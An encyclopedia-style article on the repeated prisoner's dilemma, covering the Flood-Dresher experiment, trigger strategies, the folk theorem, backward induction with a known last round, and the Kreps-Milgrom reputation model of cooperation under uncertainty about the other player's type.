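# Cooperation between agents unsure of each other, and whether a known end justifies defection

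## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means to deserve cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by exploiting the other, but if both try it, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The dilemma belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since 1950, researchers have used it to ask when agents such as people, firms, states or computer programs can work together without a contract or anyone to enforce one. The problem gets harder when the two agents will meet many times, neither is sure what sort of agent the other is, and both know the relationship will end. Game theorists and philosophers disagree about whether it then makes sense to cooperate, and about what the other agent would have to be like to deserve cooperation.

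### One round

Ann and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Ann gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Ben's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each of them an average of 2.5 per round, which is still less than 3.

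As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to reach this conclusion. How much she trusts Ben makes no difference in a single round. Even if she were certain that he would cooperate, she would still gain 2 by defecting.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. If both players are defecting and Ann alone switches, her payoff drops from 1 to 0, so she has no reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their own payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone.

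### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on the new theory at the RAND Corporation, an American centre for research on military strategy, doubted that real players would end up at the Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play a game of this kind one hundred times in a row. (The story about prisoners came slightly later, when Albert Tucker needed a way to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.)

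In the Flood-Dresher experiment, mutual cooperation earned one player half a cent and the other a full cent, while mutual defection earned them nothing and half a cent (Skyrms, 2022, *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*). Both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford course page that draws on William Poundstone's book about the dilemma, adds that the less favoured player cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times. These counts are consistent and imply earnings of 40 and 65 cents. The players would have earned 0 and 50 cents by always defecting, and 50 and 100 cents by always cooperating.

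Both players knew which round was the last, and it affected their play at the end. They mostly cooperated after about ten rounds, but the less favoured player sometimes defected because he resented the other's larger share, and the other retaliated. From round 83 to round 98, both cooperated in every round. In round 99 the less favoured player defected, and in round 100 both did.

Flood concluded that the Nash equilibrium was not a realistic solution. He later returned to the wider issue in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), a report on six experiments and analyses that compare game theory with how people actually play and bargain. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies is thin evidence about people in general, but John Nash, who read a draft, raised a more interesting objection. He replied that Flood and Dresher had run one large game rather than a hundred separate tests, and that a strategy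 in this game is a complete plan that includes reactions to what the other player has done. He agreed that always defecting was still the exact equilibrium of the large game. But he described another pair of plans, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and observed that they came very close to equilibrium over a hundred rounds. They would be a true equilibrium if the game had no fixed stopping point. Nash expected players to approximate these plans, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", and rounds 99 and 100 fit that description fairly well.

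### Many rounds with no known end

In a repeated game, the same players play a stage game, here the table above, in every round and remember what happened before. Nash's plan is now called a trigger strategy, and the version that defects forever after the other player defects once is called grim. Whether such a strategy sustains cooperation depends on how much the players care about future rounds.

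Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It can measure patience or the chance that there will be a next round. The mathematics is the same either way, and when both apply, δ is their product. A player who values the next payoff at 0.9 of the present one, and sees a 0.6 chance of there being a next round, has a δ of 0.54.

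Now suppose that Ben plays grim. If Ann cooperates in every round, she gets 3 each time, and the stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once. From then on Ben defects, the best she can do is defect too, and she gets 1 per round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

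δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what she gains by defecting once against a cooperator. The denominator is the difference between her payoff from exploiting Ben and her payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 0.5, cooperation and defection are worth 6 each. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

Rasmusen (2005) also arrives at a threshold of 0.5 in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, but from different payoffs, and the match is a coincidence. If mutual defection gave each player 2.5 instead of 1, punishment would hurt less and the threshold would rise to 0.8.

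If δ is purely a chance of continuing, then 0.5 means an expected length of only two rounds. That is surprisingly short, given that Alchian and Williams played a hundred rounds and Nash still thought constant defection was the exact equilibrium. The derivation depends on the future looking the same from every round. Rasmusen distinguishes two easily confused situations. In one, the game has a constant chance of ending after each round, so a pair who have reached round 50 can expect as many more rounds as they could at the start. In the other, the game will end at some uncertain date before a known limit, so the time left shrinks towards zero and the game behaves like one with a fixed length.

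### Threats that a player would carry out

A trigger strategy relies on a threat, and a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard called subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every point that play could reach, including points the players never reach if they follow their plans.

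Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, shows the difference. Suppose both players use it, with δ at 0.9. If Ben defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat, the two alternate in retaliating, and he gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is worth about 26.3 to him, against 30 from steady cooperation, so he has no reason to defect. (With these payoffs, the same is true for any δ above 2/3, a more demanding threshold than grim's 0.5.) The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if Ben defects anyway, perhaps by mistake, tit-for-tat requires Ann to retaliate. Doing so starts the same alternation with her getting the first 5, which is worth 26.3 to her. If she cooperates instead, steady cooperation resumes and she gets 30. She does better by not retaliating, so the equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

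Grim passes the test, provided that a player who has defected also goes on defecting, as in Rasmusen's statement of the strategy. After the first defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so defecting is the best reply. The threat is credible because it is unforgiving, but this is also unattractive, since a single slip makes both players lose everything they could have gained afterwards.

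### The folk theorem and its weakness

Cooperation is one of many equilibria of the repeated game. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone wrote it down, generalises the argument. If players give the future enough weight, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player's average payoff is higher than the minimum the others could hold them to. In the running example that minimum is 1 per round, which Ann can always secure by defecting. Skyrms recounts that Friedman published a version in 1971 in which players punish by reverting to the one-shot equilibrium, and that Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger one in 1986.

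"Almost any" includes some unfair arrangements. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting. She averages 1.5 per round and he averages 4. If each responds to any departure from this pattern by defecting for ever, neither gains by departing from it at δ = 0.9. Ann accepts this because she would get only 1 per round once both were defecting. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ.

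So the 0.5 threshold shows that cooperation between self-interested agents is possible, but gives no reason to expect it. Rasmusen calls it "meaningless" to claim that some particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Something else has to explain why two players reach one equilibrium and not another, and the obvious candidate is what they believe about each other. The basic versions of the theorem also assume that every player sees every move. Later versions relax this, but only within limits on how noisy the signals are.

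### Not knowing who the other player is

So far we have assumed that Ann knows what Ben wants. In the late 1960s John Harsanyi introduced a way to drop that assumption. Each player has a type, a set of private characteristics such as payoffs, strategy or expected length of stay, and the other players can only assign probabilities to it. Behaviour that looks irrational can then be rational for someone with unusual payoffs.

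Suppose Ben may be either an ordinary player, with the payoffs in the table, or a scrupulous one, for whom exploiting a cooperator is worth only 2 because it would bother him. The scrupulous Ben prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2) and to defect on a defector (1 against 0). He is a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates if it expects or has seen cooperation from the other. Even with these scruples, his choice depends on what he expects Ann to do. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q to him and defecting is worth 2q + (1 − q), so he cooperates when q is at least one half.

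What each player believes about the other's beliefs also matters. Suppose Ann and Ben are both scrupulous, and each knows this about the other, but each believes that the other takes them for ordinary. Ann reasons that Ben expects her to defect and will therefore defect himself, so she defects. Ben reasons the same way, and the two conditional cooperators get 1 each. They lack common knowledge that both are scrupulous. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement that both are scrupulous would provide this and correct their mistaken beliefs, but both could still defect, because each does best to defect if the other is going to.

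### Three meanings of "deserves"

David Hume described a version of the dilemma two centuries before researchers at RAND formulated it. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The one who would help first expects no help in return, so he doesn't help, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that only the farmer who helps first has to trust the other, who may show that he deserved that trust by helping in return.

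Saying that an agent deserves cooperation can mean that it is trustworthy, in the sense that it will return the help it gets. Suppose Ann has to help first, with the payoffs of the running example. If Ben returns help with probability p, helping is worth 3p to her and refusing is worth 1, so she should help if p is above one third. The calculation is the same whether he would return her help out of decency or because he needs her next year.

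People also say that an agent deserves cooperation when it is in good standing, meaning that its record meets some rule of assessment. The evidence for this is entirely in the agent's past. Or they may mean that the agent is owed cooperation because it matters for its own sake, whatever it gives back. Someone who holds this view of Ben is either adding his gains to her own payoffs, so that the numbers in the table no longer describe her choice, or accepting a duty that the payoffs do not measure.

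A person can deserve cooperation in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose Ben's corn is ripe today and Ann's will be ripe tomorrow. For twenty years Ben has helped every neighbour who helped him, but he has sold his farm and is leaving tonight for good. He is not trustworthy in the sense that matters for Ann's harvest, because he will be gone tomorrow, but he is in good standing under any rule that judges him by how he has treated his neighbours. Whether Ann owes him a day's work depends on whether the loss of his crop gives her a reason to help even though she gets nothing in return, which can't be determined from his record or his departure.

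The answers are reversed if Ben is staying and will need Ann's help for many harvests, but last year left another neighbour's corn to rot. Ann can now count on him, at least while he needs her, but his standing is bad. (Some rules would excuse him if that neighbour had cheated first, because his defection would then be justified.) A computer program that plays tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and may have a spotless record, but few people would think they owed it anything.

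In the simultaneous game, the partner who is certain to cooperate is also the one an agent gains most by exploiting, since defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. The prospect of a response in a later round can remove this incentive, and the derivation of the 0.5 threshold relied on it. A known last round has no such deterrent, and some game theorists argue by backward induction (solving the game from its last round to its first) that every earlier round lacks it too. The positions differ on whether a known end removes the reason to cooperate, and on what an agent must believe about another before cooperating with it.

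## The case that a known last round justifies defection

Suppose Ann and Ben will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, and both know this. Each wants the highest total score over the ten rounds, so a point in round 10 counts as much as a point in round 1.

### Ten rounds, solved from the last

Nothing comes after round 10, so the players face the same choice as in a single dilemma. Both defect and get 1 each, whatever they did in the first nine rounds.

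In round 9, the players know they will each get 1 in round 10 whatever they do now, so Ann adds 1 to each of her payoffs. If Ben cooperates, she gets 5 + 1 = 6 over the last two rounds by defecting and 3 + 1 = 4 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Both therefore defect again. In round 8, they know they will each get 2 from the remaining rounds. Each step back adds 1 to all four of Ann's totals and leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the same reasoning leads both players to defect in every round back to the first.

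| Round | Ann's payoff from later rounds | If Ben cooperates: she defects / cooperates | If Ben defects: she defects / cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 / 8 | 6 / 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 / 12 | 10 / 9 |

The players defect ten times and finish with 10 each, when they could have had 30 each. The loss grows with the length of the game. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, give the same argument for any finite number of rounds. They call the result disturbing because people in experiments usually cooperate for at least part of the game.

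The argument's great strength is that it doesn't depend on what Ben is like. However trustworthy he is, defecting in round 10 gives Ann a higher payoff, just as it does in a single game. His good record gives her no reason to cooperate then, because there is no later round in which anyone's reputation could affect her payoff. In earlier rounds, his character could matter only by making his later moves depend on her current one, and according to the induction they don't. So Ann doesn't need to find out whether Ben deserves cooperation. Someone who thinks she owes it to him for his own sake can object that the payoff table leaves out part of what matters, but that objection disputes the payoffs rather than the reasoning from them.

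(All this concerns which choice pays. Whether a rule of assessment would treat Ann's move as a justified defection is a separate matter, and a rule that looked at Ben's record would probably not.)

The argument is less secure in round 1 than in round 10. In the last round defection pays whatever Ben does, but over the whole game it may not. If Ben plays grim, Ann gets 5 + 9 = 14 by always defecting, and 27 + 5 = 32 by cooperating nine times and then defecting. Always defecting is her best plan only if she expects him to defect later anyway. The proof obtains that expectation from four assumptions:

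1. It is common knowledge which round is the last.
2. The payoffs are common knowledge, so neither player suspects the other of scruples.
3. It is common knowledge that both will choose rationally in every round, even after moves that nobody expected.
4. The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium.

A longer game requires more knowledge. In round 10 Ann needs to know only her own payoffs. In round 9 she also has to believe that Ben will be rational in round 10, and in round 8 she has to believe that Ben, in round 9, will believe that she will be rational in round 10. By round 1 there are nine such layers of belief. Small departures from the first two assumptions can restore cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that a slight chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat can do this, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows the same for a slight lack of common knowledge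 about the number of rounds.

A shorter proof doesn't work backwards. Take any pair of strategies that leads to some cooperation, and suppose the last time either player cooperates is in round 7, when Ann does. If she defected from round 7 on, she would get at least 1 more in that round and at least 1 in each later round, which is all she was getting before. So she has a better strategy, and the original pair was not a Nash equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium therefore leads to cooperation, but one can include a promise to cooperate that is never carried out. For example, Ann could plan to defect in the first nine rounds and cooperate in round 10 only if Ben has cooperated in all nine. Ben would get 0 nine times and then at most 5, which is less than the 10 he gets by defecting throughout, so he never takes up the offer. Ann's plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame-perfect,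 because she would break her promise if the time came to keep it.

### A public record

A natural objection is that defectors get a bad reputation. The economist Reinhard Selten tested this idea in 1978 with a story about a chain store. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) sets out the payoffs. The chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Each rival knows everything that happened in the earlier towns.

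In town 20 the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market, and the last rival enters. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in town 19 would deter no one, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all twenty rivals enter and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found the argument correct and the advice hard to believe. Fighting early to scare off later rivals seems obviously better, since the chain could fight in the first eleven towns and, if the other nine rivals stayed out, earn 45 in total, compared with 40 from sharing in all twenty.

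The same thing happens when an agent's record follows it from one partner to another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game to prepare for experiments on language models, though its proof applies to any self-interested agents. Each round pairs agents who have never met and will never meet again. One of them, the donor, can give up an amount c so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. In the next round, each agent switches roles and gets a new partner. Everyone can see the whole history of who helped whom.

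In the last round, a donor who helps loses c and gains nothing. If agents will refuse in every later round whatever the history, a donor in the current round also gains nothing by helping. Refusing in every round is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without a last round, the public record makes a difference. If donors help for as long as nobody has ever refused, a donor who helps loses c now and can expect to gain b in the next round. Helping is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least c/b. If c is 1 and b is 4, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough.

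In both of these finite games, everyone can freely see the complete record of past play, but even a spotless record doesn't help them predict what anyone will do next. They already know the payoffs and how a self-interested agent will behave in each remaining round. A record can help when observers are unsure what sort of agent made it, but the proof assumes they have no such doubt. The failure of reputation in these models depends on that assumption, so it is a much narrower result than it may appear.

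### An ending that leaves something to lose

The fourth assumption is that the stage game has a single equilibrium. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that without this assumption, a known end need not prevent cooperation. They return to the theorem in their 1996 survey of such results, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben have a third option, to fight. A player who fights gets −2 whatever the other does, and a player who doesn't fight gets −3 if the other does. The other payoffs are the same as in the running example.

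| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −2 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −2 |
| **Ann fights** | −2, −3 | −2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Mutual fighting is now one as well, since a player who stops fighting while the other continues drops from −2 to −3. The players can credibly play either one in the last round and choose between them based on what happened earlier.

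Suppose they play only two rounds and plan to cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and fight if either did not. Ann gets 3 + 1 = 4 by keeping to the plan and 5 − 2 = 3 by defecting in round 1. Defecting gains her 2 in round 1 but loses her 3 in round 2, so she cooperates even though both players know when the game ends. Over ten rounds, they can cooperate nine times and get 28 each. They still defect in round 10 because only an equilibrium of the stage game can occur in the last round.

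Under the general theorem, if each player has at least two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in a long enough game between patient players, as in the folk theorem for games without an end. Benoît and Krishna argue that what matters is whether the players can still threaten each other with a sufficiently bad ending, not how long the game is.

Ann and Ben could apply this in practice by setting aside a joint deposit of 5, which they get back after round 10 if they both announce the same division of it and lose otherwise. An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is a split that gives everything to one player, because the other would still get nothing by disagreeing. If they plan to split the deposit equally after steady cooperation and to give a defector nothing, a player who defects gains 2 but loses 2.5 at the end, so they can cooperate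 in all ten rounds.

A game with no last round can also unravel. Benoît and Krishna describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets −3. The chance that play continues falls over time towards one half but never reaches it. If defecting against a cooperator gives 5, the only equilibrium is defection throughout, but if it gives 4, cooperation can survive.

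None of this helps Ann and Ben in the original game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium and they have nothing to threaten each other with in round 10. The threat to fight may also fail to deter defection, because once someone has defected, both players would rather skip the punishment and get 1 each than carry it out and each lose 3. If they can talk before the last round, they may well agree to skip it, and a player who foresees that agreement will not fear the punishment.

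### What to believe after a surprise

Ann reasons that if she cooperated in round 1, Ben would still defect in round 2, because he is rational and expects her to be rational too. But a rational Ann was supposed to defect in round 1, so if she cooperated, Ben might stop expecting her to be rational.

Philosophers and game theorists have mostly debated this with a simpler game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981 and others later named the centipede. The players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The six-move version below uses the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

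| Move | Who chooses | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Ben's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Ann | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Ben | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

At move 6 Ben gets 8 by stopping and 7 by passing, so he stops. Ann therefore stops at move 5 to get 6 instead of 5, and Ben stops at move 4 to get 6 instead of 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, so Ann stops at move 1. She gets 2 and Ben gets 1, although they would have got 8 and 7 if both had always passed.

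Suppose that Ann passes at move 1. Ben can take 4 by stopping. If he passes, he gets 3 if Ann stops at move 3, and 6 if she passes again and he then stops. Passing is better for him if the chance that she will pass again is above one third. He may find that likely enough, since she has just made a move that, according to the theory, a rational player would never make. Ann can anticipate this reasoning. If she passes, she gets 1 if Ben stops at once, and 4 if he passes and she stops at move 3. She should pass if she thinks the chance that he will pass is above one third. So a rational Ann might pass to make Ben doubt that she is rational. But if rational players do this, passing is not a sign of irrationality, and it is unclear what Ben should conclude from it.

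Rosenthal had already asked whether a player should ignore such evidence, and his answer was to treat the other player's later moves as uncertain, like the weather. In his example, a player is more likely to make the better choice when more depends on it. At the last move, the mover stops with probability 0.9. This makes passing a little less bad for the player before, who stops with probability 0.78. The doubts accumulate as one works backwards, and long before one gets back to the first move, both players are certain to pass. Rosenthal conceded that his formula for these probabilities was hard to believe, but the doubts would still accumulate without it, as long as players think that mistakes are more likely when less depends on them.

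The game theorist Ken Binmore turned the worry into an objection to backward induction, arguing in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone had departed from the expected path. In a related objection, Pettit and Sugden argued in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989) that players who are rational at the start are not entitled to assume that they will still believe in each other's rationality in later rounds. If Ann can destroy Ben's belief in her rationality by cooperating, she can't use that belief to predict how he would respond.

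Robert Aumann replied in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, one in which they move in turn and see every earlier move, they reach the backward-induction outcome. His proof relied on the strong assumption that each player would act rationally at every point where they might have to choose, including points they know play will never reach. Critics focused on this claim about what players would do. In 1998 he showed that for the centipede game it is enough to have common knowledge, before the game starts, that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach.

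The 1998 proof has a different structure from backward induction. Consider everything that could happen consistently with that common knowledge, and suppose that move 5 is the last move that play could ever reach. Then Ann stops there and Ben gets 5. But at move 4 Ben knew that play could not get past move 5. He therefore knew that passing would bring him 5, when he could have had 6 by stopping. A rational Ben would have stopped, so play could not have reached move 5 after all. The same reasoning eliminates moves 4, 3 and 2 as the last possible move, which leaves only move 1. At no point does Aumann have to say what anyone would do after a surprise. (He wrote out the short argument at length because, he said, he had gone astray in this area more than once.)

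Ann and Ben choose simultaneously, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma isn't a game of perfect information and the 1995 theorem doesn't strictly cover it. But the proof about the last round in which anyone cooperates works in much the same way as the 1998 proof. If it is common knowledge that neither player will cooperate after round 7, a player who cooperates in round 7 knowingly passes up a gain.

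The two sides do not really contradict each other. Aumann's theorems establish that players who start with common knowledge of rationality will not cooperate, but not that a player who nevertheless sees cooperation must go on believing that the other is rational. Binmore, like Pettit and Sugden, attacks that belief. Balkenborg and Winter pinpoint the disagreement in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*. For backward induction to follow, each player must know at every point that the players will be rational from then on, but need not know that they were rational before. Ben must be able to watch Ann do something foolish and still be sure that she will never do so again. That is coherent if he thinks her move was a slip of the hand, but much less reasonable if he thinks it was deliberate.

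Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, reaches a similar conclusion about a formal dispute between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction. Both results are correct because the two men interpret "if play were to reach this point" differently. According to *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999), a weaker premise is enough. The players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational. This helps the case for defection before anyone has moved, but after Ann has cooperated, Ben may have come to believe that she will be irrational later, which the premise rules out.

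The objection shows that the certainty in the ten-round table depends on an assumption Ann can upset with her first move. Whether she should do so depends on how Ben would interpret that move. He might take it as an attempt to exploit him later, and defect, so the objection doesn't show that Ann ought to cooperate, either.

### Players who fall slightly short

Economists have also looked for cooperation among players who fall slightly short of the perfect calculation the proof assumes. In work published in 1980 and 1986, Roy Radner considered players who settle for a strategy that is close to the best one. If both play grim for ten rounds, they get 30 each. The best Ann could do against grim is to cooperate until round 10 and then defect, for 32. By playing grim she gives up 0.2 per round, or only 0.02 in a game of a hundred rounds. If both players ignore differences that small, they can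 cooperate to the end. Nash had made the same observation about Flood and Dresher's experiment.

Benoît and Krishna mention two criticisms. The first is that a loss that is small on average can add up to a large total in a long game, though in this example the total stays at 2 however long the game is. The second, which is harder to answer, is that Radner's players have to keep judging their choices by the whole game even when most of it is over. A loss of 2 is small compared with 300, but in round 100 only 3 or 5 remains to be won, so a player who reconsiders at that point has good reason to care about the difference.

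Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) kept strict maximisation and complete information but limited the complexity of the strategies. The result is easiest to understand if Ann and Ben each send a simple machine to play for them. The machine has a fixed number of internal states, each with a move attached, and it changes state according to what the other machine does. Grim needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates nine times and defects in round 10 needs ten, because it has to keep count. With nine states or fewer, the latest round in which a machine can start to defect on grim is round 9, which earns it 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, no more than cooperating throughout.

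This simple version does not apply to an agent that can count to ten, so it does little to excuse a person or a modern computer program in a short game. However, the theorem allows much larger limits on the number of states. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends it to machines with at least as many states as there are rounds, provided that one machine's limit does not grow too fast as the game gets longer.

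A third approach replaces reasoning with selection, so that strategies which earn more become more common. Suppose everyone in a population plays grim and gets 30. A newcomer that defects only in round 10 gets 32 against them and spreads. Once these newcomers are common, they get 28 against each other, and a player that defects from round 9 onwards gets 30 against them. Defection can move towards round 1 in this way without anyone working out the induction.

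The best-known simulation of this kind, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, nevertheless seemed to favour cooperation. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed this result to the limited set of strategies Axelrod had allowed, which gave the game many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. Nachbar ran new simulations that preserved the equilibria of the finite game. In these, populations could stay near an apparent resting point for a long time, with partial cooperation flourishing, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for the final outcome. But other strategies eventually exploited cooperation and drove it out.

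## The case for cooperating when the other agent might be a cooperator

Backward induction requires Ann and Ben each to be certain that the other is selfish, meaning that the other wants only the highest total from the payoff table. Kreps and colleagues relaxed this assumption by making Ann unsure about Ben. In their model, everyone knows that Ann is selfish. Ann thinks that Ben almost certainly is too, but she allows a small probability, q, that he can only play tit-for-tat. In a long enough game, this uncertainty gives a selfish Ben a reason to cooperate until near the end, and it gives Ann a reason to cooperate with him.

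### Why a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat

Three rounds are enough to see the mechanism if q is large, so let it be 0.7.

If a selfish Ben defects in round 1, he gets 5 but reveals that he is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. Both then defect in the last two rounds, and he finishes with 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If he cooperates in round 1, he gets 3 and Ann still doesn't know whether he is selfish. If she cooperates again in round 2, he can defect and finish with 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

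Ann does cooperate again in round 2. With probability 0.7 she gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player and then 5 by defecting on him in round 3. Otherwise she gets 0 and then 1. That is worth 5.9 on average, against 4.8 from defecting in both rounds. In round 1 her decision is closer. Cooperating brings her expected total to 8.9. Her best alternative is to take 5 at once, cooperate in round 2 to win back a tit-for-tat player, and defect in round 3, which is worth 8.8. (She cooperates in round 1 as long as q is at least two thirds.)

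So even if both are selfish, they cooperate in round 1. Ben gets 9 and Ann gets 4, whereas they would have gotten 3 each if they had followed backward induction.

In a longer game, much less doubt about the other agent is enough to support cooperation. The general proof uses a scale on which mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the running example and halving the result puts it on this scale. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth a = 2, and cooperating with a defector is worth b = −0.5. In the argument that follows, n is the number of rounds left.

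1. Once Ben has revealed that he is selfish, ordinary backward induction applies and both players get 0 from the rest of the game.
2. If Ann defected in the previous round, a selfish Ben defects now. A tit-for-tat player would do so, so cooperating would expose him, and it would also pay him less.
3. If Ann cooperated in the previous round, she can expect at least qn + b from the rest of the game. She only has to cooperate until Ben defects and then defect for good. Against a tit-for-tat player this earns her n, and against a selfish one it costs her at worst a single b. If she defected in the previous round, she first has to accept b to restore cooperation, and she can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b.
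4. A selfish Ben can always copy tit-for-tat. Ann would do at least as well against the copy as against whatever he does in equilibrium, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than a − b behind the other player. So Ben can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a.
5. Suppose Ann has just cooperated. If a selfish Ben defects, he gets at most a now and 0 afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at worst b now and then at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a. Cooperating is strictly better when n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

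In the running example this bound simplifies to 6/q + 2.

| Probability that Ben plays tit-for-tat | A selfish Ben is certain to imitate it while more than this many rounds remain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 602 |

The formula does not depend on the total length of the game. When q is 0.1, Ben imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 38 rounds of a hundred-round game and the first 938 rounds of a thousand-round game.

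Ann might still defect occasionally, but each time she does, Ben retaliates, and she gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Kreps and colleagues use this loss to derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. At q = 0.1 the limit is 330 rounds, however long the game. It holds in every sequential equilibrium, a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for players who are unsure of each other's types and revise their beliefs as they play. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another is better for both of them, neither defects until 63 rounds or fewer remain.

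Kreps and colleagues describe these bounds as loose. In their example, which has slightly different payoffs, Ann is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for defection in the last ten. The bounds are also loose in the three-round game above, where the formula could not have established any cooperation. The formula limits how much defection there can be, but it is a poor guide to when defection will start, a question Andreoni and Miller later studied in the laboratory.

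In this model, Ann learns little about Ben from a long record of cooperation. A selfish Ben and a tit-for-tat Ben behave identically while more than 62 rounds remain, so after 900 faultless rounds of a thousand-round game she still puts the chance that he is a tit-for-tat player at 0.1. She cooperates because either type would cooperate in return for at least the next 38 rounds. For her payoffs, that makes him trustworthy for now, even though there is a 0.9 chance that he is selfish and will exploit her as soon as he gains by it.

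### Cooperation between players who both know better

Kreps and colleagues argue that cooperation can survive even if Ann knows that Ben is selfish, so it need not depend on her being fooled or in doubt.

Suppose Ann has read a reference from a former partner of Ben's that makes clear he is selfish. Ben knows the reference exists but isn't sure she has read it, so he imitates tit-for-tat, hoping she hasn't. Ann knows he is selfish but acts as if she didn't, because she also does better when they cooperate.

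Now suppose that Ben saw her reading it, but Ann isn't sure that he noticed. Ben is selfish, Ann knows it, and Ben knows that she knows. He still imitates tit-for-tat because he expects her to cooperate. She cooperates because he may believe that she still doesn't know he is selfish. The example can be extended with any number of further steps of this kind. Cooperation remains rational until near the end as long as it is not common knowledge that Ben isn't a tit-for-tat player.

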